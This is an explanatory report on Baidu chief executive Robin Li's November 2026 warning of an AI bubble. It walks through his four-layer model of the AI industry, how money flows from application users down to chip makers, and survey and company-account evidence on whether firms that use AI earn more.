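# Robin Li's November 2026 AI bubble warning and his case for applications over models

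## Robin Li, Baidu and the four layers of the AI industry

Robin Li (Li Yanhong in Chinese name order) is the co-founder, chairman and chief executive of Baidu, a Chinese internet company that began with a search engine and now also sells artificial intelligence (AI). On 17 November 2026, he warned the APEC CEO Summit in Shenzhen that AI could turn out to be a bubble if the companies using it do not earn more. The summit is a yearly business conference where company heads and government leaders speak. It runs alongside the leaders' meeting of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies around the Pacific.

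Li's warning is essentially a claim about who pays whom in the AI industry. To understand it, readers need to know what Baidu sells and how money moves from companies that use AI to companies that make the chips.

### From search to AI

Li co-founded Baidu in 2000. It listed its shares on Nasdaq in August 2005 and in Hong Kong in March 2021, and more than 96% of its revenue in 2025 came from mainland China, according to Baidu's *Form 20-F*, the annual report that it files with the US securities regulator. Searching costs the user nothing. Advertisers bid for a place among the results and pay Baidu each time someone clicks. As late as the third quarter of 2025, Baidu (2025) reported 16.6 billion yuan of online marketing revenue out of 31.2 billion in all. (Both figures include iQIYI, a video-streaming subsidiary with its own stock market listing.)

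Baidu dates its investment in AI from 2010. Li announced the shift publicly in August 2016, when he told the company's annual conference, Baidu World, that the mobile internet era was over and AI would come next. Many people doubted it. Search advertising brought in nearly all of Baidu's money, and "AI" sounded to some like a new word from a company worried about its growth, according to 凤凰网's *李彦宏，穿越“奥德赛时期”* (2026), a friendly profile of Li on the Phoenix news site. Li responded by spending on research and development. He told shareholders in a 2021 letter that Baidu had put more than 100 billion yuan into it over ten years, at a time when the company's yearly revenue had only just passed 100 billion.

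The same profile quotes Li telling an interviewer in 2025 that Baidu does best when success depends almost entirely on how advanced the technology is, and that in such cases he will accept nine failures in ten. This rule fits slightly awkwardly with his view that the money in AI lies in applications, where success often depends on subsidies and sales staff.

Driverless cars fit the rule better. Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, began charging passengers in Beijing in November 2021, before Baidu launched its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, in early 2023. Since February 2025, all Apollo Go cars in mainland China have run without a human driver.

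### The four layers

Li divides the AI industry into four layers. From bottom to top, they are chips, cloud infrastructure, models and applications, each resting on the one before, as the technology journalist 李 (2026) quotes him in *百度做AI，是“赶晚集”还是长期主义？*. Baidu abbreviates the layers to four Chinese characters, 芯云模体, the last of which is short for the word for an AI agent. Li says the stack formed over the decade from 2016 to 2026, according to 第一财经's *百度李彦宏：AI下一幕是智能组织* (2026), a report by the business news service Yicai.

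Jensen Huang, co-founder of the American chip maker Nvidia, divides the industry into a "five-layer cake", with energy beneath the chips. Li mentioned it in Shenzhen and attributed the extra layer to America's relative shortage of energy, as 凤凰网's *李彦宏APEC再提黄仁勋“五层蛋糕”理论* (2026) reported. Baidu's annual report also describes a "full AI stack of four layers", but they differ from Li's four. They are infrastructure, which includes chips, followed by framework, models and applications. The framework is the software library engineers use to build and train models. Li's version is the useful one for following money, because each of its layers is something that companies buy and sell.

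The first layer is chips. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and using it requires a huge amount of multiplication. Graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, known as AI accelerators, do many of these multiplications at once. Nvidia and Baidu's chip subsidiary, Kunlunxin, both sell them. The buyers are mostly cloud companies and large AI developers, which generally buy the chips outright.

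For the buyer, this is capital expenditure, meaning money spent on things that will last for years, such as chips, buildings and power equipment. The buyer pays at the start but spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chips, so most of the cost reduces profits in later years. The chip maker records the whole sale as revenue when it delivers.

The cloud company puts the chips in data centres and rents out their computing power. Baidu calls its version GPU cloud and sells it by subscription, so customers pay for the capacity whether or not they use it. Some pay in advance and sign for several years, according to 财新网's *财报公告* (2026), a sponsored article about Baidu on the site of the financial magazine Caixin.

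They rent it for one of two jobs, training or inference. To train a model, a developer runs vast amounts of text, images or other data through it and adjusts its numbers until its output is good. This can take months, all of it before the first sale. Inference is running the finished model, which happens every time somebody asks it for something. According to *百度要建AI新工厂* (魏 and 鲁, 2026), Li said at Baidu World in November 2026 that training used to account for most of the demand for AI computing, but that both now account for large shares. He expects inference to drive the growth in chip demand from here on.

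Rent for training and rent for inference look the same to a cloud company, but the money can come from different sources. Inference rent rises and falls with the use of a product, while a developer can pay for training with investors' money before it has any users.

The next layer is the models. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can build many different applications on. Baidu's is ERNIE, and OpenAI's GPT models are probably the most familiar. The developer usually sells access to the model rather than the model itself. A customer's software sends a request over the internet, the model returns an answer, and the developer charges by the token. A token is the unit of text or other data that a model reads and writes, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. A firm that sends in a contract of 3,000 tokens and gets back a summary of 500 pays for 3,500 tokens,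 usually at different prices for reading and writing. The price doesn't depend on the quality of the summary.

Baidu sells tokens through its Qianfan platform, which carries ERNIE alongside models from other companies. Resellers also sell tokens. Li has complained that suppliers can charge very different prices for the same model, and that resellers take no responsibility for how well it works, according to *李彦宏首提“组织进化三原则”，判断AI下一幕是智能组织* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua (新华网).

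Applications are the products that people and companies use. Their makers earn money from sources such as subscriptions, advertising, per-job fees and taxi fares, but sometimes they earn nothing. Baidu began charging for its better ERNIE model inside ERNIE Bot in November 2023, then made the chatbot free for everyone in April 2025, though each answer still requires computing power.

More and more of these products are agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a web browser or a company's database to carry out a task over many steps. An agent asked to reorder stock might look up what is left in the warehouse, compare suppliers, draft the order and check its draft. Li connects the growth of inference with agents because an agent reads and writes tokens at every step, so one task can use far more of them than one chatbot reply.

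The top layer also includes tools that companies build for their own use. If a bank builds a loan-checking tool on a model bought by the token, there is no application vendor. The tool's value shows up in the bank's own costs and sales, so software companies' revenue reflects only part of the value of this layer.

### One yuan on its way down

Suppose an insurer pays a software company one yuan, or 100 fen, for an agent that handles claims. This example uses invented shares to show the real route the money takes. The software company keeps 50 fen for its programmers, sales staff and profit, and spends the other 50 on tokens. The model developer keeps 20 fen and pays a cloud company 30 to rent GPUs. The cloud company uses 12 for electricity, buildings, staff and profit, and the remaining 18 go towards the cost of the chips.

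The chip maker gets none of those 18 fen because the cloud company paid for the chips before the insurer signed anything. The cloud company is now earning back what it spent. Revenue enters at the top of the stack and moves down, but the big spending happened earlier, at the bottom, based on a guess about how much revenue would come.

Suppose the insurer finds that the agent costs more than it brings in or saves. The insurer may keep paying for a while out of an innovation budget, but eventually it cancels. The software company then buys fewer tokens, and the model developer needs less computing power. The chip maker keeps the money from past sales and loses only future orders. The cloud company bears the loss on the chips it has already bought, unless a customer has signed a long contract and must keep paying to rent them. Every layer below the insurer therefore depends on the agent being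 profitable for it, which is why Li's warning concerns the companies that use AI as well as those that make it.

In practice, money moves between the layers in a less orderly way. A company can rent computing power directly and skip two layers. A model developer can pay for years of training with its investors' money. Baidu works at all four layers and is often its own customer.

### Baidu's three AI categories

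Baidu does not report its revenue by Li's layers. In November 2025, in response to investor feedback, it introduced an "AI-native view" of its business, with three categories that cut across its older divisions. The figures for these categories come from Baidu's internal management accounts and are unaudited.

AI Cloud Infra is, in Baidu's definition, AI infrastructure and platform services for enterprises and the public sector. This is mainly the cloud layer, and GPU cloud belongs here. (Baidu's 2025 releases have no "GPU Cloud"; they have "subscription-based revenue from AI accelerator infrastructure". It appears to be the same thing. Li put the GPU cloud growth of late 2025 at 143% in Benzinga's *Full transcript Baidu Q1 2026 earnings call*, and Baidu had published exactly that number under the older label.)

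Baidu's revenue categories match the four layers only loosely. Baidu places Qianfan in the model layer, but Qianfan is a platform service. 第一财经's *百度集团：第三季度收入308亿元，净利润14亿元* (2026), a summary of Baidu's latest results, mentions Qianfan's token sales directly after GPU cloud. AI Cloud Infra therefore very likely includes model revenue as well as rental revenue. Chips have no category of their own, and Baidu's definitions don't make clear where Kunlunxin's sales to outside customers would go.

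AI Applications covers software for particular uses, most of it sold by subscription. Baidu's main examples are Baidu Wenku, a document library turned into a writing and design tool; Baidu Drive, an online file storage service; and Digital Employee, an AI product for businesses. This is Li's application layer, but its definition, which covers "AI-native or AI-powered" products, is broad enough that it could include Drive subscribers who pay for storage and never use the AI.

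AI-native Marketing Services is also application revenue, though it comes from advertising budgets. Advertisers pay for agents that, as Baidu explains on its investor website, question potential customers over several rounds and forward the promising ones. They also pay for digital humans, which are computer-generated presenters. Baidu's application revenue in Li's sense therefore includes both this category and AI Applications.

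Even the two together leave out AI in search, which is a large omission. By October 2025, about 70% of Baidu's mobile search result pages contained AI-generated content, so search is probably its most widely used AI application. But Baidu's *Announcement of the Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Results* (2026) puts traditional search advertising under Legacy Business. If AI answers raise or lower Baidu's advertising revenue, most of the change will appear there.

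In that announcement, Baidu also divides Baidu General Business, which is everything except iQIYI, into Baidu Core AI-powered Business, Legacy Business and Others. The three AI categories make up nearly all of Baidu Core AI-powered Business.

None of the three categories includes robotaxi revenue. Apollo Go belongs to a separate division, Intelligent Driving. The announcement has a robotaxi heading under Baidu Core AI-powered Business, but it lists rides and cities there, not revenue. For 2025 the three categories add up to 39.8 billion yuan, and the AI-powered business total is 40.0 billion. Rounding alone could explain the difference, and at most it leaves about 0.4 billion yuan for robotaxis and anything else. Robotaxi fares are therefore either a very small part of the AI total or counted outside it, perhaps in Others.

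## What Li said in Shenzhen and what "bubble" means in it

Li spoke on two panels on the morning of 17 November, one in Chinese and one in English, according to *李彦宏：AI在应用层渗透低于预期* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news site The Paper, also carried by the finance portal East Money. He gave the bubble warning on the second panel, but gave some of his reasoning for it on the first.

### The first panel

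The opening discussion was about the Asia-Pacific economy in general. Li shared the stage with Robin Zeng, who runs the battery maker CATL, and with the heads of the mining company Rio Tinto and the US Chamber of Commerce. He went through his four layers and said the greatest value lies in applications. He said chips, cloud and models deliver value only when companies put AI to work, as Guan Cong (2026) reported for Caixin in *AI应用带来合作机遇*.

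His example was the driverless taxi. More than a million people die on the world's roads each year, Li said, and driverless cars are about ten times as safe as human drivers. (The "ten times" is his own figure, and Baidu runs such cars.)

Zeng then asked Li whether today's scientific models were good enough and whether anyone had built an "AI Einstein". Li said no, explaining that AI can work for days or even months on a problem that somebody has specified but is still poor at finding problems (Zhou Chunmei, 2026, *共绘亚太经济新图景*, Securities Times). If Li is right, better models alone won't spread AI through the economy, because people inside companies still have to work out what to use it for.

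### "Most urgent" and "most exciting"

The second panel was about building an open AI ecosystem. The panelists were first asked to sum up AI in 2026 with a phrase starting with "most", Xinhua reported in *如何共同做大亚太AI合作蛋糕* (2026). Mastercard's chief executive chose "most creative". Wang Xingxing, the founder of the humanoid robot maker Unitree, chose "most exciting". Li chose "most urgent".

*“最激动人心”与“最紧迫”* (Hu Shujuan and Liu Jia, 2026), in Yicai, gives the fullest account of Li's explanation. Li said the technology had improved very quickly over three years, while spending had perhaps doubled each year or more. Companies had paid a lot for computing power, token use was high, and rents for computing were climbing, yet most companies had not seen a clear rise in revenue or profit from AI. If "we" could not solve this, he said, the AI bubble that everyone worries about might become real, so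 the urgent job was to find the uses that really suit AI. The Paper also reports that Li called the uptake of applications "below expectations".

Wang was excited about progress in robots that the public hasn't seen yet, which he said was moving faster than the visible advances. For him, the main obstacle is generalisation, meaning a model's ability to handle situations it did not meet in training. He wants one robot with one model to start work in any home without retraining. He thinks a breakthrough may be close, and he was already worried that robot companies that make tens of thousands of machines a year might suddenly have to make millions and then repair them.

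Hu and Liu conclude that Li and Wang don't contradict each other, because they are looking at different stages of the same process. That seems mostly right, but the two men differ on whether the models are good enough. Li told the panel that large models are already very capable and that companies have failed to benefit from them. Wang is still waiting for a model that is good enough for his robots. In Li's terms, the obstacle to useful robots is in the model layer, so the advice to "find the right application" applies more to offices than to Unitree.

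### How firm was the warning?

Li said that AI could prove to be a bubble if a particular problem goes unsolved, not that it already is one. AsiaOne's *Baidu CEO says AI investment must deliver profits to avoid bubble* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that the concern "could well become a reality". AFP's *Le patron du géant chinois Baidu pointe le risque de «bulle»* (2026) includes the same condition and adds "not yet" to his statement that most companies haven't gained.

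The reports differ in small ways that affect the argument. Guan Cong's second article for Caixin, *李彦宏：企业要为AI重塑组织架构* (2026), paraphrases Li more bluntly, as saying that AI has a bubble if most companies' profits do not grow after they adopt it. That is closer to a definition than a forecast. Combined with Li's statement that most companies have not gained, it would mean that the bubble is already here. In the Reuters, AFP, The Paper and Yicai reports, there is still time to avoid a bubble, so Li very likely meant the milder version.

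The Paper also reports Li as saying that "many" companies see no clear gain, while Reuters, AFP and Yicai report "most". Almost nobody would dispute "many", but "most" means more than half of the companies using AI, which could be wrong.

A third difference is whose profits Li meant. 凤凰网's *百度CEO李彦宏敲响警钟* (2026), a commentary on the Phoenix news site, refers to companies that have invested heavily in AI, which could mean cloud companies and model developers. However, AFP quotes Li asking whether all the companies that use AI see their revenue and profits rise, and TechNode's *Baidu’s Robin Li warns of AI bubble risk* (2026) also says businesses are failing to turn adoption into profit. The commentary is the weaker source here, so it is safer to assume that Li meant companies that use AI.

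He was also optimistic. Reuters reported that he called AI an "inevitable trend", and according to the Phoenix commentary, he said there is no lack of demand for AI, only of time for people to understand it. This is compatible with the warning, because a technology can succeed in the long run even if the people who paid for the first round of equipment lose their money when customers arrive too late.

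### The argument in four premises

Li made his case in conversation, but it can be set out in steps:

1. Spending on computing power and tokens is multiplying.
2. The value of that spending must finally be captured in applications.
3. Most companies that use AI see no clear gain in revenue or profit.
4. If that lasts, the spending was a bubble.

Premises 1 and 3 are factual claims that anyone with the right data could check today. Premise 4 is a prediction. Premise 2 is a general claim about how the industry works, and its plausibility depends on how strong a claim one takes it to be.

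Li's figure for the growth in spending was rough, since he qualified it with "perhaps". Part of the growth comes from higher prices. If rents for computing rise by 20%, a company pays 20% more for the same chips and needs a larger gain to break even.

The premise about applications has a modest reading and an ambitious one. On the modest reading, nobody wants a chip for its own sake, so the money that pays for chips must eventually come from people who find AI useful. This is hard to deny. The ambitious reading is that the companies making applications will keep the largest share of the money. That doesn't follow. A chip maker with few competitors could take most of what users pay, even though every yuan of it came in through an application. Li's warning needs only the modest reading. (His advice about where companies should put their effort may need the ambitious one.)

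His driverless taxi is another example of an application that can create value without being paid for all of it. If the car is as safe as he says, some of the benefit goes to pedestrians who would otherwise have been hit, and they don't pay a fare. So an application can be very valuable to society and still not earn enough to cover the cost of its chips.

Li's premise about companies' profits is the one that surveys can test. It seems slightly at odds with his remark to the audience the same day, reported by The Paper, that combining AI, agents and data immediately improves efficiency and results in almost every setting. The two statements can both be true. If an agent halves the time an accounts department spends on invoices, but the company keeps the same staff on the same pay and finds nothing more useful for them to do, profit falls by the cost of the tokens. Li's own explanation is that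 companies have not reorganised themselves around AI.

The prediction is the weakest step because it assumes that customers who see no gain in profit will stop paying, when they may have reason to continue. If every insurer in a country buys an agent to handle claims, and competition forces them all to pass the savings on to policyholders, no insurer's profit rises. But an insurer that cancelled its agent would have higher costs than its rivals and would lose customers, so they all keep paying their AI suppliers indefinitely. Whether there is a bubble therefore depends on whether companies are better off with AI than they would be without it. Li asked whether they earn more than before, which is easier to measure but slightly different.

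The prediction also leaves out consumers. People pay for a chatbot or an AI writing tool because they like it, and their money helps pay for data centres whether or not companies using AI become more profitable. Li's argument would still work if consumer spending were small compared with the cost of the chips, but he would need to show that.

### Three meanings of "bubble"

People use "AI bubble" for at least three different things.

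The familiar meaning of "bubble" in financial news is *overpriced shares*. Investors pay more for a company's shares than its future earnings justify, and the price falls when they notice. Shareholders bear the loss, along with anyone who lent them money.

*Overbuilt capacity* means that companies build more data centres and buy more chips than customers will pay to use at prices that cover the cost. Some of the equipment then stands idle, or its owners rent it out at a loss.

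*Unprofitable use* means that a company buying AI gets back less than it spends, though its suppliers may be doing very well.

Each of these problems can exist without the others. Shares can be overpriced while every data centre is full, if investors expected the industry to grow faster than it does. A government can pay for too many data centres even if no shares are overpriced. AI use can be unprofitable for years while every chip is busy, as long as customers keep paying out of hope or habit.

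Li spoke during a fall in share prices. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American index dominated by technology companies, dropped 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). The PHLX index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). AFP wrote that the resignation of Nvidia's Jensen Huang, which turned out to be brief, had added to investors' worries. It also recalled that Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, had warned the agency in October that if investors lost confidence in AI's future profits and share prices fell, the result could threaten financial stability.

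Georgieva was talking about overpriced shares, but Li, as far as the reports show, did not mention share prices. He started from unprofitable use, asking whether the companies that use AI earn more. He contrasted those poor returns with spending on computing power, so he feared overbuilt capacity. If customers decide that AI isn't worth the money, nobody will pay for much of that computing power.

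Neither the autumn sell-off nor a recovery in share prices would settle whether Li is right. Shares can fall because interest rates rise or a chief executive resigns. By Li's own account, computing rents rose in the same season that chip makers' shares fell.

### How a disappointed customer lengthens the payback

The link from unprofitable use to overbuilt capacity is easier to see with numbers. All of the following are invented.

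A company spends 1,200 million yuan on a data centre, and expects the chips to last five years. When customers have rented all of it, they pay 500 million yuan a year between them. Electricity, staff and upkeep cost 100 million, which leaves 400 million a year. The company gets its money back in three years, and the last two years bring a profit of 800 million. (This ignores interest, which would make every case below worse.)

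One of the customers is a software company that sells a customer-service agent. A retailer pays it 10 million yuan a year for the agent, which works and saves the retailer 6 million a year in staff costs. After a year, the retailer notices that it has lost 4 million on the deal and cancels. The software company then needs less computing power, so it rents less when its contract ends.

One retailer makes no visible difference to the data centre. But suppose customers like this one ultimately fund 40% of the rent, and they all leave after the first year. Rent falls to 300 million. Idle chips use less electricity, but the building and most of the staff remain, so running costs fall only to 80 million. That leaves 220 million a year. The centre recovered 400 million in the first year, and at this new rate it needs over three and a half more years to recover the rest.

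The owner might then cut prices to fill the empty space. Other data centre owners have empty space too, so they also cut prices, and no new customers come. If rents drop by a fifth, the centre has 160 million left over each year.

| Invented case, in million yuan | Rent per year after year one | Left over per year | Time to recover 1,200 | Result after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All customers stay | 500 | 400 | 3 years | 800 profit |
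| 40% of the rent disappears | 300 | 220 | about 4 years 8 months | 80 profit |
| 40% disappears and rents drop by a fifth | 240 | 160 | 6 years | 160 loss |

In the last case, an agent that works leads to overbuilt capacity, and the chips wear out or become obsolete before they have paid for themselves.

A five-year rental contract would protect the data centre only for as long as the software company stayed in business.

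A lower price for the agent could have kept the retailer as a customer. At 5 million yuan a year, the retailer would gain 1 million and renew. But the same work would then bring in half as much money, and the data centre would earn less unless the lower price attracted enough new customers or each chip could serve more of them. Making AI profitable for its users can therefore lengthen the payback period for its suppliers. Li hopes better applications will solve the problem, but this depends on them being worth more to the customer, since cheaper ones might only shift the loss to suppliers.

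### Can there be a shortage and a bubble at once?

Li also told the panel that the supply of computing power is very tight all over the world. The Paper reports that he added that almost every company needs AI cloud services. DeepSeek, a Chinese model developer, similarly cited a lack of capacity when users ran into limits on their chats, according to a TechNode headline of 16 November.

This looks like a problem for his warning. When customers queue for something and its price rises, people usually conclude that suppliers should make more of it, so it seems odd to worry about idle chips when buyers can't get enough of them.

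The answer depends on why the customers are buying. Guan reported Li as saying that token use is growing fast because many companies have bought usage quotas for their employees. The company sets aside a budget, the staff use up their tokens, and the data centre fills before anybody knows whether the work was worth it. Model training paid for with investors' money is similar. Both kinds of demand are real and push up rents today, but neither shows that AI is worth the money to the people using it.

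Another invented example shows how a shortage could turn into a surplus. Data centres have 80 units of computing power and customers want 100. Of these, 50 are for companies that have checked their results and know AI pays, 30 are for staff quotas, and 20 are for training funded by investors. Demand exceeds supply by 20 units, so rents rise and owners order more chips. Two years later, the data centres have 120 units. By then, disappointed companies have halved their quotas and nervous investors have halved their funding for training. Demand is now 50 plus 15 plus 10, or 75 units, and 45 stand idle.

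The shortage in this example protected no one, because it encouraged building that later proved excessive. But if the companies that know AI pays had raised their demand from 50 to 100 in those two years, total demand would have been 125 and there would still be a shortage. Whether there is excess capacity depends on how fast that group's demand grows, which is more or less Li's point about applications.

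So a shortage now doesn't rule out a bubble later, though it is some evidence against Li. Companies that accept higher rents year after year probably get something for their money, even if it doesn't appear as profit. Their decisions when the quotas run out will be stronger evidence. If most companies renew at full price after seeing a year of results, the premise that AI brings them little will look doubtful, or at least irrelevant to the bubble. If they cut back while new data centres are still opening, Li's fear will look justified.

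Baidu has a stake in whether the shortage of computing power lasts. Li told the panel that internet companies like his used to need few physical assets, and that AI has forced them to buy large amounts of computing power. Such a company profits during the shortage but will be left with idle chips if it ends.

### The case that the spending will pay

Other executives at the summit were more optimistic. On another panel, Karan Bhatia, Google's global head of public affairs, spoke of an economy driven by AI and said Google's AI was already cutting costs in several sectors, partly by making health care and farming more efficient, AFP reported. Suzanne Clark of the US Chamber of Commerce had made a similar case on the first panel with Li. Zhou quotes her as saying that AI should save the American health system a lot of money, and that the small businesses using AI most were hiring the fastest.

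If they are right, Li's premise about companies' profits is wrong or will soon be out of date. But their evidence is thin. Google sells AI, so Bhatia has an obvious interest. Clark's small businesses may be hiring because of AI, or they may be growing companies that buy new tools and take on staff at the same time, and hiring doesn't show that they are making a profit. Even a large saving in health care would have to be compared with the cost of the computing behind it before it could justify the spending.

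Wang offered a better reason to think that there will be buyers for the chips, although he raised it as a worry. He expects robots to need far more computing power than most people imagine. If his breakthrough comes soon, robots could use the capacity that disappointed office customers leave empty, and today's data centres might look too small. But the owner of the invented data centre above had five years to earn back its money, so a robot boom in the sixth year would have come too late. Li's question about revenue and profit also applies to Wang's robots, which would have to earn their buyers enough to justify the price.

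## Whether companies that use AI earn more, and Li's explanation

Li's claim that most companies see no clear gain from AI roughly matches what executives report in surveys. But executives can easily miss a gain, and studies of company records give more mixed results.

### What executives report

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries about AI between 4 May and 8 June 2026, and weighted the answers by each country's share of the world economy. According to *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 80% of those who use AI in their jobs said it had made them more productive, but only 37% of all respondents credited it with any increase in their organisation's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes, roughly operating profit). That 37% had barely changed in a year, although the share of organisations using AI on a large scale rose from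 38% to 44%. About 6% of respondents attributed at least 5% of EBIT to AI and called its impact significant.

The 80% and the 37% measure different kinds of things. For the 80%, McKinsey gave people a list and asked "which of the following describe your experience" of AI tools at work. Anyone who felt a little faster could choose "Improves my productivity". McKinsey doesn't publish the wording of the EBIT question, so it is unclear how many of the other 63% thought AI had no effect and how many didn't know. Li's "most companies" fits these answers if it means most respondents couldn't point to a gain.

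Another large survey found even less effect from AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) covers nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. AI was in use at 69% of the firms, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. More than two thirds used AI themselves, for an average of only an hour and a half a week. The executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, according to the NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, so the results don't cover the agents that companies adopted later in 2026.

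For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues asked 734 American finance executives near the end of 2025 how much AI had changed output per worker, revenue and staff numbers. To check the answers about output per worker, they subtracted the percentage change in staff from the percentage change in revenue to get an implied productivity gain. If AI raised revenue by 1% and cut staff by 0.4%, for example, the implied gain would be 1.4%.

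The implied gain for 2025 averaged 0.6%, and the gains executives reported directly were consistently larger. Baslandze and colleagues think the gains are probably taking longer to show up in revenue. They point out that the gains executives reported for 2025 are close to those implied by the executives' own forecasts for 2026. But the same people made both estimates, so perhaps they overestimate AI.

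None of this evidence is specifically about China, where Baidu earns nearly all its money. Two of the surveys leave China out, and McKinsey gives no separate figures for China.

### From a worker's hour to a company's profit

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known study of AI in a real workplace, found a clear gain for workers. It covered 5,172 customer-service workers at a large American software company. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with workers who were still waiting. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats, and the worker could use, edit or ignore them.

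Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The less skilled improved by about 30%, while the most skilled became only slightly faster and their quality fell a little. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience without it. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not observe wages or the company's overall demand for labour, and they did not set out to measure profit.

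An invented example shows how little such a gain can add to profit. A company has revenue of $100 million and profit of $10 million, and it spends $2 million on customer-service wages. If its workers become 15% faster, they can solve the same number of problems in 13% fewer hours, which saves about $260,000 in wages if the company cuts those hours. After paying $60,000 for the AI assistant, it gains $200,000, and its profit rises by 2%. If it keeps everyone on and has no more problems for them to solve, its profit falls by 0.6%.

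Profit often moves by more than 2% for other reasons, such as a new customer or a change in exchange rates. An honest finance director might therefore answer "no clear effect" whether AI slightly raised or slightly lowered profit, so executives' answers can't show which happened. They also can't show what would have happened to a company that went without AI while its competitors used it.

Most companies that use AI seem to keep their staff. Only 14% of McKinsey's respondents at organisations using AI said it had helped to shrink the workforce over the past year. A year earlier, 32% had expected it to. Some of the time workers save presumably goes into better service. Some is lost to coordination between departments, approvals and repeated checking, according to *百度世界2026，李彦宏讲了一件所有CEO都关注的事* (2026), a column on the technology site DoNews that is friendly to Baidu.

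### What company accounts show

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compared the accounts of large American companies that use AI with those of companies that don't, which avoids relying on executives' guesses. It found no significant link between revenue per employee and deep AI adoption, in which AI carries out tasks inside a company's business processes. Only 5.7% of the companies had reached this stage by 2025, up from 1% in 2022, and two thirds of the most advanced adoption in 2025 was in the technology sector. A comparison based on perhaps thirty deep adopters could easily miss a moderate gain.

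The same study did find a significant link between AI adoption and share valuations among technology companies. If investors are paying more for companies that have adopted AI but whose revenue per employee has not risen, they may be correctly anticipating later profits or overpaying.

A 2026 study found that AI adoption raised labour productivity at companies in the EU and the United States by about 4% between 2019 and 2024, mostly at large firms. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of how researchers measure AI use in organisations, lists the study, which matched a European Investment Bank survey with company accounts.

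The 4% rise in labour productivity came through "capital deepening", which means that each worker had more equipment or software. Companies have to pay for these, so labour productivity can rise without any rise in profit. This result makes it hard to argue that AI does nothing for companies, but it doesn't show that they earn more.

### Anthropic's $17 billion

It seems odd that companies buy so much AI if they gain so little from it. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026).

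Anthropic's revenue is a cost to its customers, though. Suppose a company pays $1 million a year for Anthropic's coding tools. Anthropic receives that $1 million whether the company's profit rises, falls or stays the same. If the tools save the company $1.5 million in contractors' fees, its profit rises by $500,000. If it uses them to add features that nobody pays for, its profit falls by $1 million. If it cancels $1 million of other software because its staff can now build their own, its profit stays the same.

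The third case is probably quite common. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with coding agents. Some of Anthropic's growth may therefore come from money that would otherwise have gone to other software companies.

Still, the growth is evidence against a strong version of Li's premise. Customers who pay by the token can usually cut their spending quickly, and curiosity is unlikely to explain a twelvefold rise in sales. Finance directors also see these costs early, because operating expenses, unlike the cost of chips, reduce profit straight away. Baslandze and colleagues found that operating expenses such as subscriptions, services and training make up 65% of AI spending at small firms and 54% at large ones.

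Some evidence suggests that AI coding tools in particular are worth paying for. Chen and Stratton (2026), another study in the *From the firm- to the application-level* review, used records of 200 million work events to study firms that adopted two such tools, and found moderate gains in output without a loss of quality. Michael Chui of McKinsey says companies plan to spend more on coding and complex reasoning because these uses have "demonstrated value".

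Li's premise is compatible with Anthropic's revenue if a minority of companies does most of the buying. In the American survey, the median small firm expected to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, while the median firm with at least 500 workers expected to spend $300,000. About 30% of those larger firms planned to spend more than $1 million. Large firms also benefited most in the study of EU and American companies.

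This weakens the step from Li's premise to his warning. He counts companies, but a data centre's owner cares how much they spend. If nine small firms get nothing from AI and cancel, while one large firm gets a lot and doubles its order, the data centre may still be full even though most of the companies were disappointed.

Anthropic's accounts also give some support to the warning. Its quarter-over-quarter revenue growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%, and it made an operating loss of $567 million. It had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic needs its customers to buy far more than they do now, so there could be too many data centres even if all its current customers are satisfied.

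### The motor and the factory

Li had given his explanation for the missing profits on 12 November 2026, five days before the Shenzhen panels, in his opening speech at Baidu World. He said AI had not produced the expected economic benefits because companies had replaced the motor without redesigning the factory, Xinhua reported. The analogy compares AI to electricity, and the redesigned factory stands for the "intelligent organisation", his term for a company redesigned around tasks that people and agents share. He also said that no company becomes more competitive overnight by using a few AI tools, according to DoNews.

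Li offered three principles for building such a company, the first of which was to break down the boundaries between jobs. He regards the job as a unit of the industrial age and expects companies to become networks of tasks. Two broad types of job would remain, "builders" who create new things and "sellers" who win other people's trust.

Baidu's cloud business is an example, described in *如何让AI推进智能组织建设？* (2026), a Ziniu News report that relies on Baidu's own figures. Work used to pass from sales staff, who understood the customer's industry, to a delivery team, who installed the product, and then to developers, who improved it from feedback. Baidu now has "forward-deployed engineers" who do all three jobs, and they have applied AI in more than 100 business settings.

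His second principle is to turn what experienced employees know into something the company owns. Li argues that this knowledge belongs to the employee until it is put on a company platform, where it becomes an advantage that competitors can't copy or poach. DoNews gives the example of an agent that Baidu built with the control centre of southern China's power grid. The agent uses more than 10,000 records of past faults to help diagnose new ones in local power lines, which used to take specialists over an hour each.

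The third principle is to design work as a closed loop, which Li summarized as "measurable + looping = continuous evolution". If a company can measure a result objectively, its agents can try something, check the result and try again. Baidu tested this in a team of about 100 people that develops visual-recognition products. Three members, working with agents, built a first version of a system in two weeks and tested it in real use within a month. After they connected it to real business data, the response time for customers' requests fell from about a month to days.

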